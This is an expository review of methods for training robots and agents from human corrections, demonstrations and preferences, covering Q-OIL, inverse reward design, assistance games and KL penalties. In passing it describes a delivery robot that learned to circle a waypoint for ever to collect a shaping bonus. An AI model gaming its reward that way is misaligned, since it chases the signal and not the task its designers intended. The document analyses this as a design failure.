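Researchers often test correction methods with simulated people, who typically step in when the robot chooses a bad action and then show it a good one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumption with real behaviour. Eight people who knew how to control robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL's method. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its value estimates, V* for states and Q* for actions.

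People reacted to a lack of recent progress rather than to single bad actions. Progress, measured as V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), was lower before takeovers, while the robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available one, whether or not people took over. For example, a person may step in when an arm hovers beside a pen for a second, even if it has made no obvious mistake. A model based on stalled progress identified 61 per cent of the moments at which people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on bad actions. However, only 18 per cent of the moments it flagged were real interventions, so much of the timing remains unexplained.

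The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by how much longer it made the route to the goal than the best action would. The expert policy scores 1 by definition, while the human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and the corrections 3.16. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it started. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

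The final policies also tended to choose different actions from the people, and their choices scored at least as high under Q*. Since both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, the researchers think the people and the policies had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. This difference may also make the corrections look worse than they were, because Q* scores each action as if the expert policy took over afterwards, so it can underrate the first step of a grasp that the expert policy would not finish.

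### Why the bonus must not spread backwards

Q-OIL, the method from this study, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step under human control. Training a single critic, the network that estimates action values, on the reward plus the bonus fails badly.

Suppose the arm drifts from a good state A into a bad state B, where a person takes over and moves it back. With b = 0.5, the corrected action in B gains a bonus of 0.5. Once the policy has learned that action, the value of being in B rises too, and the value of drifting there from A rises by 0.99 × 0.5 if γ is 0.99. Even ten steps before the takeover, the bonus adds 0.45, in a task where the reward for success is 1. The bonus therefore gives the agent an incentive to drift into B, much as the delivery robot had an incentive to keep circling its waypoint.

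Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn from different targets:

Task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b applies only to corrected steps. The policy maximises the optimistic critic, so it tries the corrected action in B. But both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never includes a bonus, so the policy gains nothing by drifting from A to B. The policy is also weakly encouraged to imitate corrections directly.

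This bonus isn't potential-based shaping, and it can temporarily make a mediocre human action look better than a good one. Its influence fades as the robot gains experience. If, after one correction, the robot takes the same action in the same state nine times without help, the average bonus for that action is b/10.

In simulation, Q-OIL's success hardly changed as the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5, but the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large. In a 20 × 20 grid, the bonus spread to every state the single-critic agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

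In a separate comparison, four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL succeeded most often and needed the fewest interventions. On a physical arm, it did 10 to 50 per cent better than the alternatives on three tasks with almost 30 per cent less human effort, although one person supervised all the training. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model on two tasks with two arms. With Q-OIL, the model put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of trials, but it never did so when trained with the same method without the bonus. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the figures were 70 and 30 per cent, from only ten trials each.

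Q-OIL's lead over other methods was largest with the weakest experts. With simulated corrections from a perfect expert, most methods learned quickly and plain imitation was competitive. In Sriraman and colleagues' theory, too, imitation does worst when the expert is noisy.

### Preferences and mixed-quality data

Other recent methods address the same credit problem. When a person rescues a failing run, ordinary value learning passes some of the reward for success back to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the takeover as a preference for the human's action over the one the robot proposed. A second network estimates progress from camera images and finds the stretch before the takeover where things went wrong. If the critic rates the robot's action at 0.6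 and the correction at 0.5, the method subtracts up to 0.1 from the value targets for that stretch. Across five tasks, the method's average success rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL.

That method assumes that the human's action was better. In Q-OIL's data this was true in barely half of some participants' corrections. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, make the preference conditional. A learned gate sets how strongly a correction pulls on the policy, and its target is

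σ(Q(human action) − Q(policy's action))

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two values are the same. The pull therefore weakens as the policy's own actions improve, although it is still at half strength when the critic rates both actions equally.

In one of their tasks, corrections carried information missing from the reward. The robot had to press a bell, and a success classifier gave a reward of 1 when it did. A policy trained without preferences learned to reach the bell quickly, but it often moved sideways close to the bell, which could tip it over. People had corrected the arm towards an approach from above, and the policy trained with preferences learned that approach. The corrections could not replace the reward, however, as only 34 per cent of attempts succeeded without reinforcement learning on the success reward.

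Mo and colleagues also tested deliberately vague help on a sandbag-moving task, where the operator only steered the arm out of danger, not closer to the goal. Their method's success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while that of a method that partly imitates corrections fell from 66 to 30 per cent.

In work published in 2019, Celemin, Maeda and colleagues let people give even vaguer advice, saying only which way a movement should change, such as further left. The robot used movement primitives, which describe a whole trajectory with a few adjustable numbers. Each piece of advice shifted the trajectory slightly, and reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward refined the result and limited the damage from bad advice. On tasks such as writing letters and catching a ball in a cup, learning was 4 to 40 times as fast with advice as without it.

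*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human data to limit where the agent searches. The method learns a region of actions close to what people did. The policy can choose whichever action the critic scores highest within that region, and a penalty pushes it back if it leaves. On a cable-routing task, adding a penalty for departing from human-like actions inside the region cut success from 90 to 45 per cent, in one training run of each version. On a gear-fitting task, the policy did slightly better without the region.

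Poor corrections are especially likely with humanoid robots, because the operator has to match her whole body and both hands to the robot's pose before she can help. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, found that even skilled operators began their corrections by hesitating or pulling a hand back. A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied the hesitation and did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations, both at erasing a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster.

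Their own method treats the recordings as data of mixed quality. Its critic gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose half the recorded runs from some state end in success, worth 1, and half in failure, worth 0. An ordinary critic would value the state at 0.5. If better-than-expected outcomes count nine times as much as worse-than-expected ones, the estimate is 0.9, closer to what a competent operator could achieve from there. The policy then learns to favour actions that improve on the critic's estimate. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent with the toaster.

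### Weaker results for HIL-SERL

Several of these papers used HIL-SERL as a baseline, and it did far worse than in the original tests. The table shows average success without human help:

| Source | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 12 tasks | 100% | 49.7% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, 5 tasks | 58.0% | – | 82.5% |
| Mo and colleagues, 3 tasks | 50.0% | 34.0% | 79.3% |
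| *ReF-HIL*, 5 tasks | 5.0% | 42.3% | 96.3% |

The individual results behind the averages differ widely. Mo and colleagues measured 98 per cent for HIL-SERL on the bell and 16 per cent on the sandbag. In the *ReF-HIL* tests, HIL-SERL reached at most 16.7 per cent on any of the five tasks, and plain imitation of corrections beat it on all of them, the reverse of the original finding. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had people supervise HIL-SERL in simulation, it also failed to learn within the allotted practice.

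Each team used its own tasks and adapted the system to its own setup, so these results are not failed replications. Training time probably matters too. The *ReF-HIL* method reached 90 per cent success on its tasks after 18 to 63 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL's original policies trained for at least an hour. But time can't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for over 140 minutes on an assembly task and it reached only 10 per cent. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's, and the same caution applies to the comparisons in which HIL-SERL first did so well. Together, the results support the general approach of combining sparse reward, demonstrations and corrections, but they don't justify expecting near-perfect success within two hours on a new task.

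### Tasks that only people can judge

Every HIL-SERL experiment relied on an automatic test for success. In 2021, Rohin Shah and colleagues launched BASALT, a competition with tasks for which such a test is hard to write. Like the diamond competition, it takes place in Minecraft, but its four tasks are defined by short English descriptions: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task but no reward function. Teams could also collect other kinds of human feedback.

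To rank the agents, human judges watched videos of two of them attempting the same task and said which had done better. A rating system similar to Elo turned these comparisons into scores. The judging took place after training, so an agent could not learn to exploit it as it might exploit a reward model.

The team that won in 2021 used demonstrations only to teach its agent to move around the world as people did. It trained an image classifier on human labels to recognise what was in view, and wrote a program by hand to choose the next behaviour. The organisers reported that the three winning teams used very different methods and did well on different tasks, but had similar overall scores.

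In 2022, teams could start from OpenAI's Video PreTraining models, which had learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in a huge collection of videos. Human players still scored far higher than the best agents. Because teams could combine demonstrations, labels and handwritten rules, it is unclear from the rankings how much each contributed. But the rankings do show that imitation, even on that scale, was not yet enough for an agent to build a house that judges liked as much as a person's.

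## What should an agent conclude about the reward from being steered?

Suppose a robot clearing a table swings its arm towards a vase, and the owner pushes the arm away. The robot can treat the push as an instruction, move its arm as directed and carry on. Or it can treat the push as evidence that the owner doesn't want the vase touched, in which case it should also avoid the vase tomorrow, and perhaps the glass bowl next to it.

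Behavioural cloning treats human input as instructions, while inverse reinforcement learning treats it as evidence of what the person wants. The second approach could be more useful, because a robot that has inferred what its owner wants can act on that in situations where she has never steered it. But the inference requires an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their actions, and if that assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the opposite of what she wants.

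### Every input as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe many forms of steering with one formula. A person picks an input c from the set C of inputs she could have given. Each input stands for some robot behaviour, ψ(c). The more this behaviour earns under the reward she has in mind, r_θ, the more likely she is to pick it:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β·E[r_θ(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β·E[r_θ(ψ(c′))])

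The sum runs over every input c′ in C, and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward. The formula takes an expectation, E, because an input such as "avoid the rug" fits many different runs. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best input. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best. If C contains only two clips and β is 1, this is the preference formula of Christiano and colleagues.

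| Input | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two clips | The chosen clip |
| Demonstration | Any run she could have performed | The demonstrated run |
| Push on the arm | Any push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Staying put for the rest of the run, or carrying on |
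| Praise or scolding | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected |
| Written reward | Any reward she could have written | What a robot with that reward does in training |

To learn from an input, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability that a person with that reward would have given the input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the robot's planned reach past the vase is worth 1 under one reward and −1 under another, and stopping is worth 0 under both. With β = 2, a person switches the robot off 12 per cent of the time under the first reward and 88 per cent under the second. If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, pressing the switch raises the probability that the reach was bad from 50 to 88 per cent. The model also treats doing nothing as a choice, so the agent counts every run the person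 doesn't stop as approval.

An agent can combine several inputs by multiplying their probabilities. In a case study with a simulated robot arm, a written reward that worked in two training scenes was compatible with many other rewards, some of which brought the arm too close to a person in new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison ruled out those unsafe rewards.

### A written reward as evidence

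*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes what an agent should infer from a written reward. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive through lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind:

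P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β·E[w*·φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote and w* is the list she wants. φ(ξ) counts the features of a run ξ, such as steps on grass, and the average is over the runs a robot with reward w̃ would make in the training environment M̃. Since M̃ contains no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on those runs. Rewards that penalise lava heavily therefore explain Alice's choice just as well as the reward she wrote does. The agent learns a good deal about grass but remains uncertain about lava.

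An exact calculation would require the agent to plan for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second treats the written reward as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

The agent also has to plan cautiously, because maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and a detour around one cell of lava reduces the reward by 4. The average weight is 0, so an agent that maximises the average reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent plans for the worst case among its sampled rewards, so it compares −10 for crossing with −4 for the detour and takes the detour.

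They tested this on grid maps. In the harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava in far fewer runs than the literal one. Both robots did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

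The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that later agents ask the designer about unfamiliar things. Inverse reward design has a more basic weakness, which is that it assumes the written reward works in training. In Booth and colleagues' study, many of the experts' rewards failed even in training, often through the same mistake. Inverse reward design models errors as random, so it cannot correct for a mistake that many designers share.

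### When the agent has the wrong menu

The choice formula also requires the agent to know what else the person could have done. People who demonstrate with primitives can choose only from the primitives they have. Suppose an owner has two buttons for each used cup, "shelve it" (A) and "leave it" (B). The robot can also load the dishwasher (C), but she has no button for that. The learning program wrongly assumes that she does. It considers two possible rewards:

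| | A: shelf | B: leave | C: dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards are equally likely at first, and β is 2. The owner presses A. If the agent knows that only A and B were available, the probability of this choice is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 under reward 1 and e/(e + 1) = 0.73 under reward 2, so the agent should assign reward 1 a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.73), or 55 per cent. If it wrongly thinks C was also available, the two probabilities become e²/(e² + 2) = 0.79 and e/(e + 1 + e²) = 0.24, and reward 1 gets 76 per cent. Reward 1 gets a higher probability in this case because the agent treats the fact that she didn't use the dishwasher as evidence that she doesn't want it used.

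More data makes this worse. If reward 2 is the true one, the owner will press A about seven times in ten and B the other three. After ten such choices, an agent with the right menu assigns reward 1 a probability of only 24 per cent. It would load the dishwasher, which has an expected value of 0.76, against 0.62 for the shelf. An agent with the wrong menu assigns reward 1 a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, because its assumptions make even a press of B slightly more likely if reward 1 is true.

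Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied which errors of this kind matter most. In four grids with lava, simulated people gave the best demonstration on a randomly chosen menu, and the agent interpreted it using a different menu. Regret is the reward the agent lost compared with an agent that knew the true menu:

| Agent's menu compared with the person's | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
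|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Both | 0.04 |
| Larger | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | −0.001 |
| Larger | Only the agent's menu | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Only the agent's menu | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not matter. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst almost 25. These can happen when the person's best available demonstration is the worst one on the agent's menu. For example, a person who can show only two long routes through lava will pick the one with slightly less lava. If all the other routes on the agent's menu are shorter and safer, the agent concludes that she likes long routes and lava. When the agent's menu includes every option on the person's, her choice still beats at least one alternative, which limits the damage.

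Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large menu when the true one is unknown. This sensibly guards against the worst errors, but the dishwasher error came from assuming too large a menu. The same mistake caused the error in another of their experiments, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The agent assumed she had rejected a safe route that ended elsewhere, and its regret was 0.67.

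When a person steers by choosing among primitives, a designer can avoid the problem by recording the available options, as Rahtz and colleagues' interface does. Nobody can list the options of someone who moves a robot's arm by hand, because they depend on her strength, her skill and what she happened to think of.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even if the agent's model of the person is perfect, different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, for example when they differ only by potential-based shaping. Suppose a delivery robot learns from a driver whose discount factor is 0.99. She would behave the same way if her reward included a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 at the waypoint, so the robot can't tell whether it does. If the robot infers the reward with the shaping term and then plans with a discount factor of 0.989, the shaping no longer cancels. Each visit to the waypoint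 then earns (0.99 − 0.989) × 1,000 = 1, the same bonus that made the robot circle it for ever.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove general results of this kind for the standard models of human behaviour, including the noisy choice model. Rewards inferred with the noisy model are fairly unambiguous as long as the agent uses them in the environment where it learned them. But this isn't guaranteed with a different discount factor or in an environment that responds differently to actions. If the agent is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases, so typical errors may be much smaller.

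A wrong β does less harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the noisy model tolerates any error in β. Halving β and doubling every reward gives the same predictions, so the inferred reward can change scale to compensate. It can't do so when the candidate rewards are fixed. In the cup example, an agent that assumed β = 1 would give reward 1 a probability of 53 per cent after the ten choices, instead of 24 per cent.

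People also depart from the model in ways that no value of β can describe. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of how people build houses in Minecraft. A model trained to build as a noisy optimiser predicted people's actions very poorly, with a cross entropy of 12.2, compared with 1.9 for a model trained on recordings of people playing (lower is better). The model trained on recordings predicted better when it could use the player's earlier actions as well as the current state. Corrections also depend on history. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over after a spell without progress, so an agent that attributes the takeover to the action just before it may well pick the wrong action.

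Behaviour alone can't separate people's biases from their rewards, so an agent can't correct for the biases just by learning both from what people do. Someone who always leaves her reading glasses on the table may want them there or may keep forgetting them. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm looking for the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available. The person may not know her own reward either. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on this problem, gives the example of divisive foods such as durian, which people have to taste before they know whether they like them.

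### Agents that ask

An agent that knows which parts of the reward are uncertain can ask about them. Someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to watch how close it comes to a person. Using ordinary inference, the robot could then conclude that its distance from people hardly matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from a diagnosis of which features the teacher neglected. Their method keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot then asks the teacher to compare pairs of paths, choosing the comparisons that would reduce its uncertainty most, and tells her which features to watch.

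In simulation, the corrected starting point alone improved the reward by 13 per cent after five questions, compared with the standard way of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although some participants disliked having to focus on a single feature. The robot was given the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show that a robot can reliably find them. In simulation, when the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then fell, because answers about that feature alone gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

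In an assistance game, the agent can act while it is still learning the reward. The person and the agent share a reward, but only the person knows its parameters. Both act in the same environment, so the agent benefits from asking, waiting or experimenting whenever this leads to better help later. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), agents trained this way learned to ask without words. An assistant that was unsure about an object moved into its partner's field of view and watched the response.

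Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea to house building in Minecraft. Only the player sees the plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1, whoever makes it. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next actions, and the assistant chooses its own actions by searching through possible futures. With a simulated player, it built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent. Real players rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. When a player broke one or two blocks that the first assistant had placed wrongly, it often removed the other wrong blocks as well, so it was treating the correction as evidence about the plan.

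This comparison put imitation at a disadvantage. The imitator had recordings of only nine sessions with a human helper, although it had first trained on 10,000 simulated building sessions. The other assistant could practise on many houses, with an exact score for every block. Laidlaw and colleagues could provide that score because they had the plans for the houses, but nobody has plans showing what every household considers tidy.

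Staying uncertain does not guarantee that a person can correct the agent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. They have a stack of two. The shape the person wants requires the next block at the side, but an L-shape, which the robot thinks more likely, allows the next block at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that she ignores its reactions, it expects someone who wants an L to choose the side half the time. With a prior of 25 per cent for the shape she wants, a block at the side raises this only to

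(2 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 40 per cent

The robot therefore completes the L, and it would have done the same if she had put the block on top. Nothing she can do on this turn gets her the right shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remedy this by having the robot assume that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. If she wanted an L, she would put the block on top, because that rules out the other shape. So if she puts it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the other shape. They prove that in a certain class of games, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in one step. The robot will misunderstand her if she wants an L but places the block at the side without thinking about the robot. They argue that it is still easier to control, because its behaviour depends more on what she does.

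Assistance games remain hard to solve in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same pair plays repeatedly, and allows the person's preferences to change from round to round. It also proves that there are fundamental limits when the person adapts. According to the retrospective on early work in this field, these games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, the default in AI was the much cruder method of training a reward model on human preferences and then optimising it.

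### Doing without an inferred reward

Direct imitation avoids most of these assumptions, because a cloned policy needs no menu, no β and no discount factor for the person. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to understand someone's preferences and using it only to imitate her. For imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to be true as long as it leads to the right behaviour.

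The drawback of imitation is that the agent also copies the limits of the person's menu. If the owner has only two buttons, an agent that imitates her will put cups on the shelf for as long as it runs, while an agent that infers the reward and assumes the right menu can discover that she would prefer the dishwasher. However, its only evidence for this is how often she leaves a cup on the table, and that evidence is only as good as the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

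An agent can also help a person without copying her or inferring her reward. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train assistants to increase how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. If a task has a reliable test for success, as HIL-SERL's tasks do, the agent needs to infer a reward only for wishes the test leaves out, such as approaching the bell from above.

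## Does behaviour that people supply survive once reward takes over?

People usually steer an agent early, by demonstrating a task or correcting its first attempts. Reinforcement learning then runs for much longer to increase a reward, which may not cover everything in the demonstrations, such as reaching for a bell from above. Ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing specific to preserve behaviour that came from a person.

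Suppose a woman teaches a robot to move a cup from her desk to a shelf. She hesitates for two steps before grasping the cup and spends another two carrying it around her laptop instead of over it. Her demonstrations last 24 steps. The only reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a robot that copies her gets a return of 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.786. Removing the hesitation raises the return to 0.802, and so does carrying the cup over the laptop. She would welcome the first change but strongly object to the second. Each adds the same 0.016, so training favours both equally.

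A habit can disappear even if it doesn't lower the reward. A neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so an update that speeds up the grasp may also change the route, and returning to the old route earns no extra reward.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a real case. A robot arm had to insert a lid into an opening one edge at a time, in a set order, because pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts. A policy trained with HIL-SERL, which combines a success reward with demonstrations and corrections, inserted the lid every time but did not follow the prescribed order in 16 per cent of trials. The paper does not say whether the reward during training checked the order. If it didn't, following the order earned the robot no extra reward. If it did, 45 minutes of practice were not enough for the policy to learn the order reliably.

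### A penalty for moving away

One common protection is to charge the agent for departing from the policy it started with, written π₀. Training then maximises

E[R] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that the new policy π takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π takes actions that the old policy π₀ rarely took. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

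For a single choice, the best policy follows the same rule as in the example of the cabinet drawers, with Z as the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(R(a)/β) / Z

To check this, solve the formula for R(a), which gives β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z, and put the result into the objective. What remains is

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. In a task with many steps, the same rule holds if we replace R with an action value that counts later rewards and penalties.

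Now suppose that the demonstrations lead the robot to take the safe route around the laptop 90 per cent of the time, and that the risky route pays 1 more. The odds in favour of the safe route start at 9 to 1, and training changes them to 9·exp(−1/β):

| β | Odds, safe to risky | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 89% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

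The two routes are equally likely at β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.46, and most of the change happens fairly close to that value. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A team that rescales its reward without adjusting β can therefore erase a habit it wanted the agent to keep.

More consistent demonstrations help little when β is low. For the agent to keep taking the safe route half the time at β = 0.1, the original policy π₀ would have to take the risky route only about once in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 choices. The penalty for taking the risky route would be infinite if π₀ gave it a probability of exactly zero, but the usual neural networks give every available action a nonzero probability.

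The penalty is also asymmetric, because it is large when a policy starts doing something that π₀ almost never did but can be small when the policy stops doing something π₀ often did. If the woman went around the laptop in only half of her demonstrations, a policy that never does so gets a penalty of just β·log 2, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish the detour from the hesitation. If both were equally common in the demonstrations and reduced the robot's reward by the same amount, any β that preserves one would also preserve the other. Someone has to decide which habits matter and specify that separately, for example by blocking the route over the laptop.

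### Skills that earn nothing yet

OpenAI used a penalty of this kind for a different purpose in 2022, when it fine-tuned its Video PreTraining models in Minecraft. The agent earned rewards for obtaining the items that lead up to a diamond pickaxe. With the penalty, the best agent made the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. Without it, an agent that started from the same policy still obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items that policy could already obtain. An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost nothing.

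The likely explanation is that the agent lost skills before they could earn any reward. The training videos showed people smelting iron in furnaces, so the imitating policy could probably do it to some extent. But that ability earns no reward until the agent has mined stone and iron, and training on logs and planks can overwrite it before the agent reaches a furnace. The penalty kept such skills available, and OpenAI reduced it during training so that the agent could gradually move away from how people play.

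Designers can fade out an imitation term in the same way. The policy then minimises

L_RL + λₜ·L_BC

where L_RL falls as the expected return rises, L_BC is the behavioural cloning loss, and the weight λₜ shrinks towards zero. Q-OIL's bonus for corrected actions also fades, as the robot gathers its own experience.

Fading works well if the demonstrations only had to show the agent where to find reward, but it is a poor way to preserve a constraint. Suppose that in the laptop example β starts at 1 and halves every hour, and the robot always reaches the best policy for the current β. The safe share is 77 per cent at first, 55 per cent after one hour, 14 per cent after two and 0.3 per cent after three.

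### A frozen policy with small adjustments

A designer can also freeze the imitated policy and train a second network to adjust its movements. The robot then executes

a = a_base + a_res

where a_base is the frozen policy's movement and a_res, the residual, is the learned adjustment.

Iavorskaia and colleagues trained the frozen policy on 20 demonstrations. A second network adjusts that policy's movements. Its output layer starts at zero, so at first the robot moves exactly as the frozen policy would. An operator watches and takes over when the arm is about to fail. The difference between her movement and the frozen policy's then becomes a training target for the second network. The robot also loses up to 0.05 reward for each of the last three steps before she takes over, compared with the 10 it earns for success.

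The training loss also penalises the squared size of the adjustment. This penalty is closely related to the KL penalty, because when two policies choose movements with the same fixed random spread σ, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their average movements divided by 2σ².

The researchers trained each method three times on five tasks, with 20 minutes of practice for the easy peg and 45 for the others. The table shows average success in per cent:

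| | Easy peg | Hard peg | Lid | Cable, 2 cameras | Cable, 3 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Naive adjustments | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Res-HIL | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| ResFiT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |

The naive version used human takeovers but left out the zero start, the imitation loss and the reward penalty before takeovers. ResFiT, an earlier method, started from 100 demonstrations and learned its adjustments without human help. Both did far worse than imitation alone with the same number of demonstrations. A bad adjustment can still spoil every movement a frozen policy proposes, even though the policy's weights don't change. ResFiT may need much more practice than it had here, so these results are stronger evidence of the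 risk of short training runs than of a flaw in the method.

On the easy peg, the researchers also removed parts of Res-HIL one at a time. Without the zero start, training still reached 100 per cent success but took 16 minutes instead of 8. Without the reward deduction before takeovers, success was 92 per cent after 30 minutes, and without the imitation loss it was only 20 per cent. They did not test removing the penalty on the size of the adjustment. Its weight was 0.005, compared with 0.4 for the imitation loss, so the imitation loss was probably the main reason the robot stayed near the demonstrated behaviour.

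Res-HIL inserted the lid in the prescribed order in every trial, but a successful insertion took 5.98 seconds, against 2.04 for HIL-SERL. With seven steps per second and γ = 0.97, a success reward of 10 is discounted to 2.8 at the slower pace and 6.5 at the faster one. The reward therefore strongly favoured speed, yet the policy stayed close to the frozen policy's 6.79 seconds. The loss that preserved the order probably also preserved the slowness. It hindered speed less on the easy peg, where Res-HIL cut the time from 6.37 to 2.67 seconds.

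### Language models under further training

Developers of language models usually follow the same order, first training a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then applying reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the second stage somewhat like natural selection. Its training method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each one relative to the group.

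Suppose a behaviour appears in a share p of the answers, and these score g standard deviations higher than the others. Relative scores average zero over the group, so the behaviour's own average is (1 − p)g, and each batch of training strengthens it in proportion to

p(1 − p)g

If the behaviour scores worse than the alternatives, g is negative and training weakens it. A habit present in 90 per cent of answers then declines at a rate of 0.09 times the size of g. At 99.9 per cent, the rate is about 0.001 times the size of g, or 90 times slower, because the model rarely produces anything else. Thorough imitation training therefore delays the loss of a habit even without a penalty. But the decline accelerates as the alternative spreads, and it is fastest when the two are equally common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores similar "rich-get-richer" effects.

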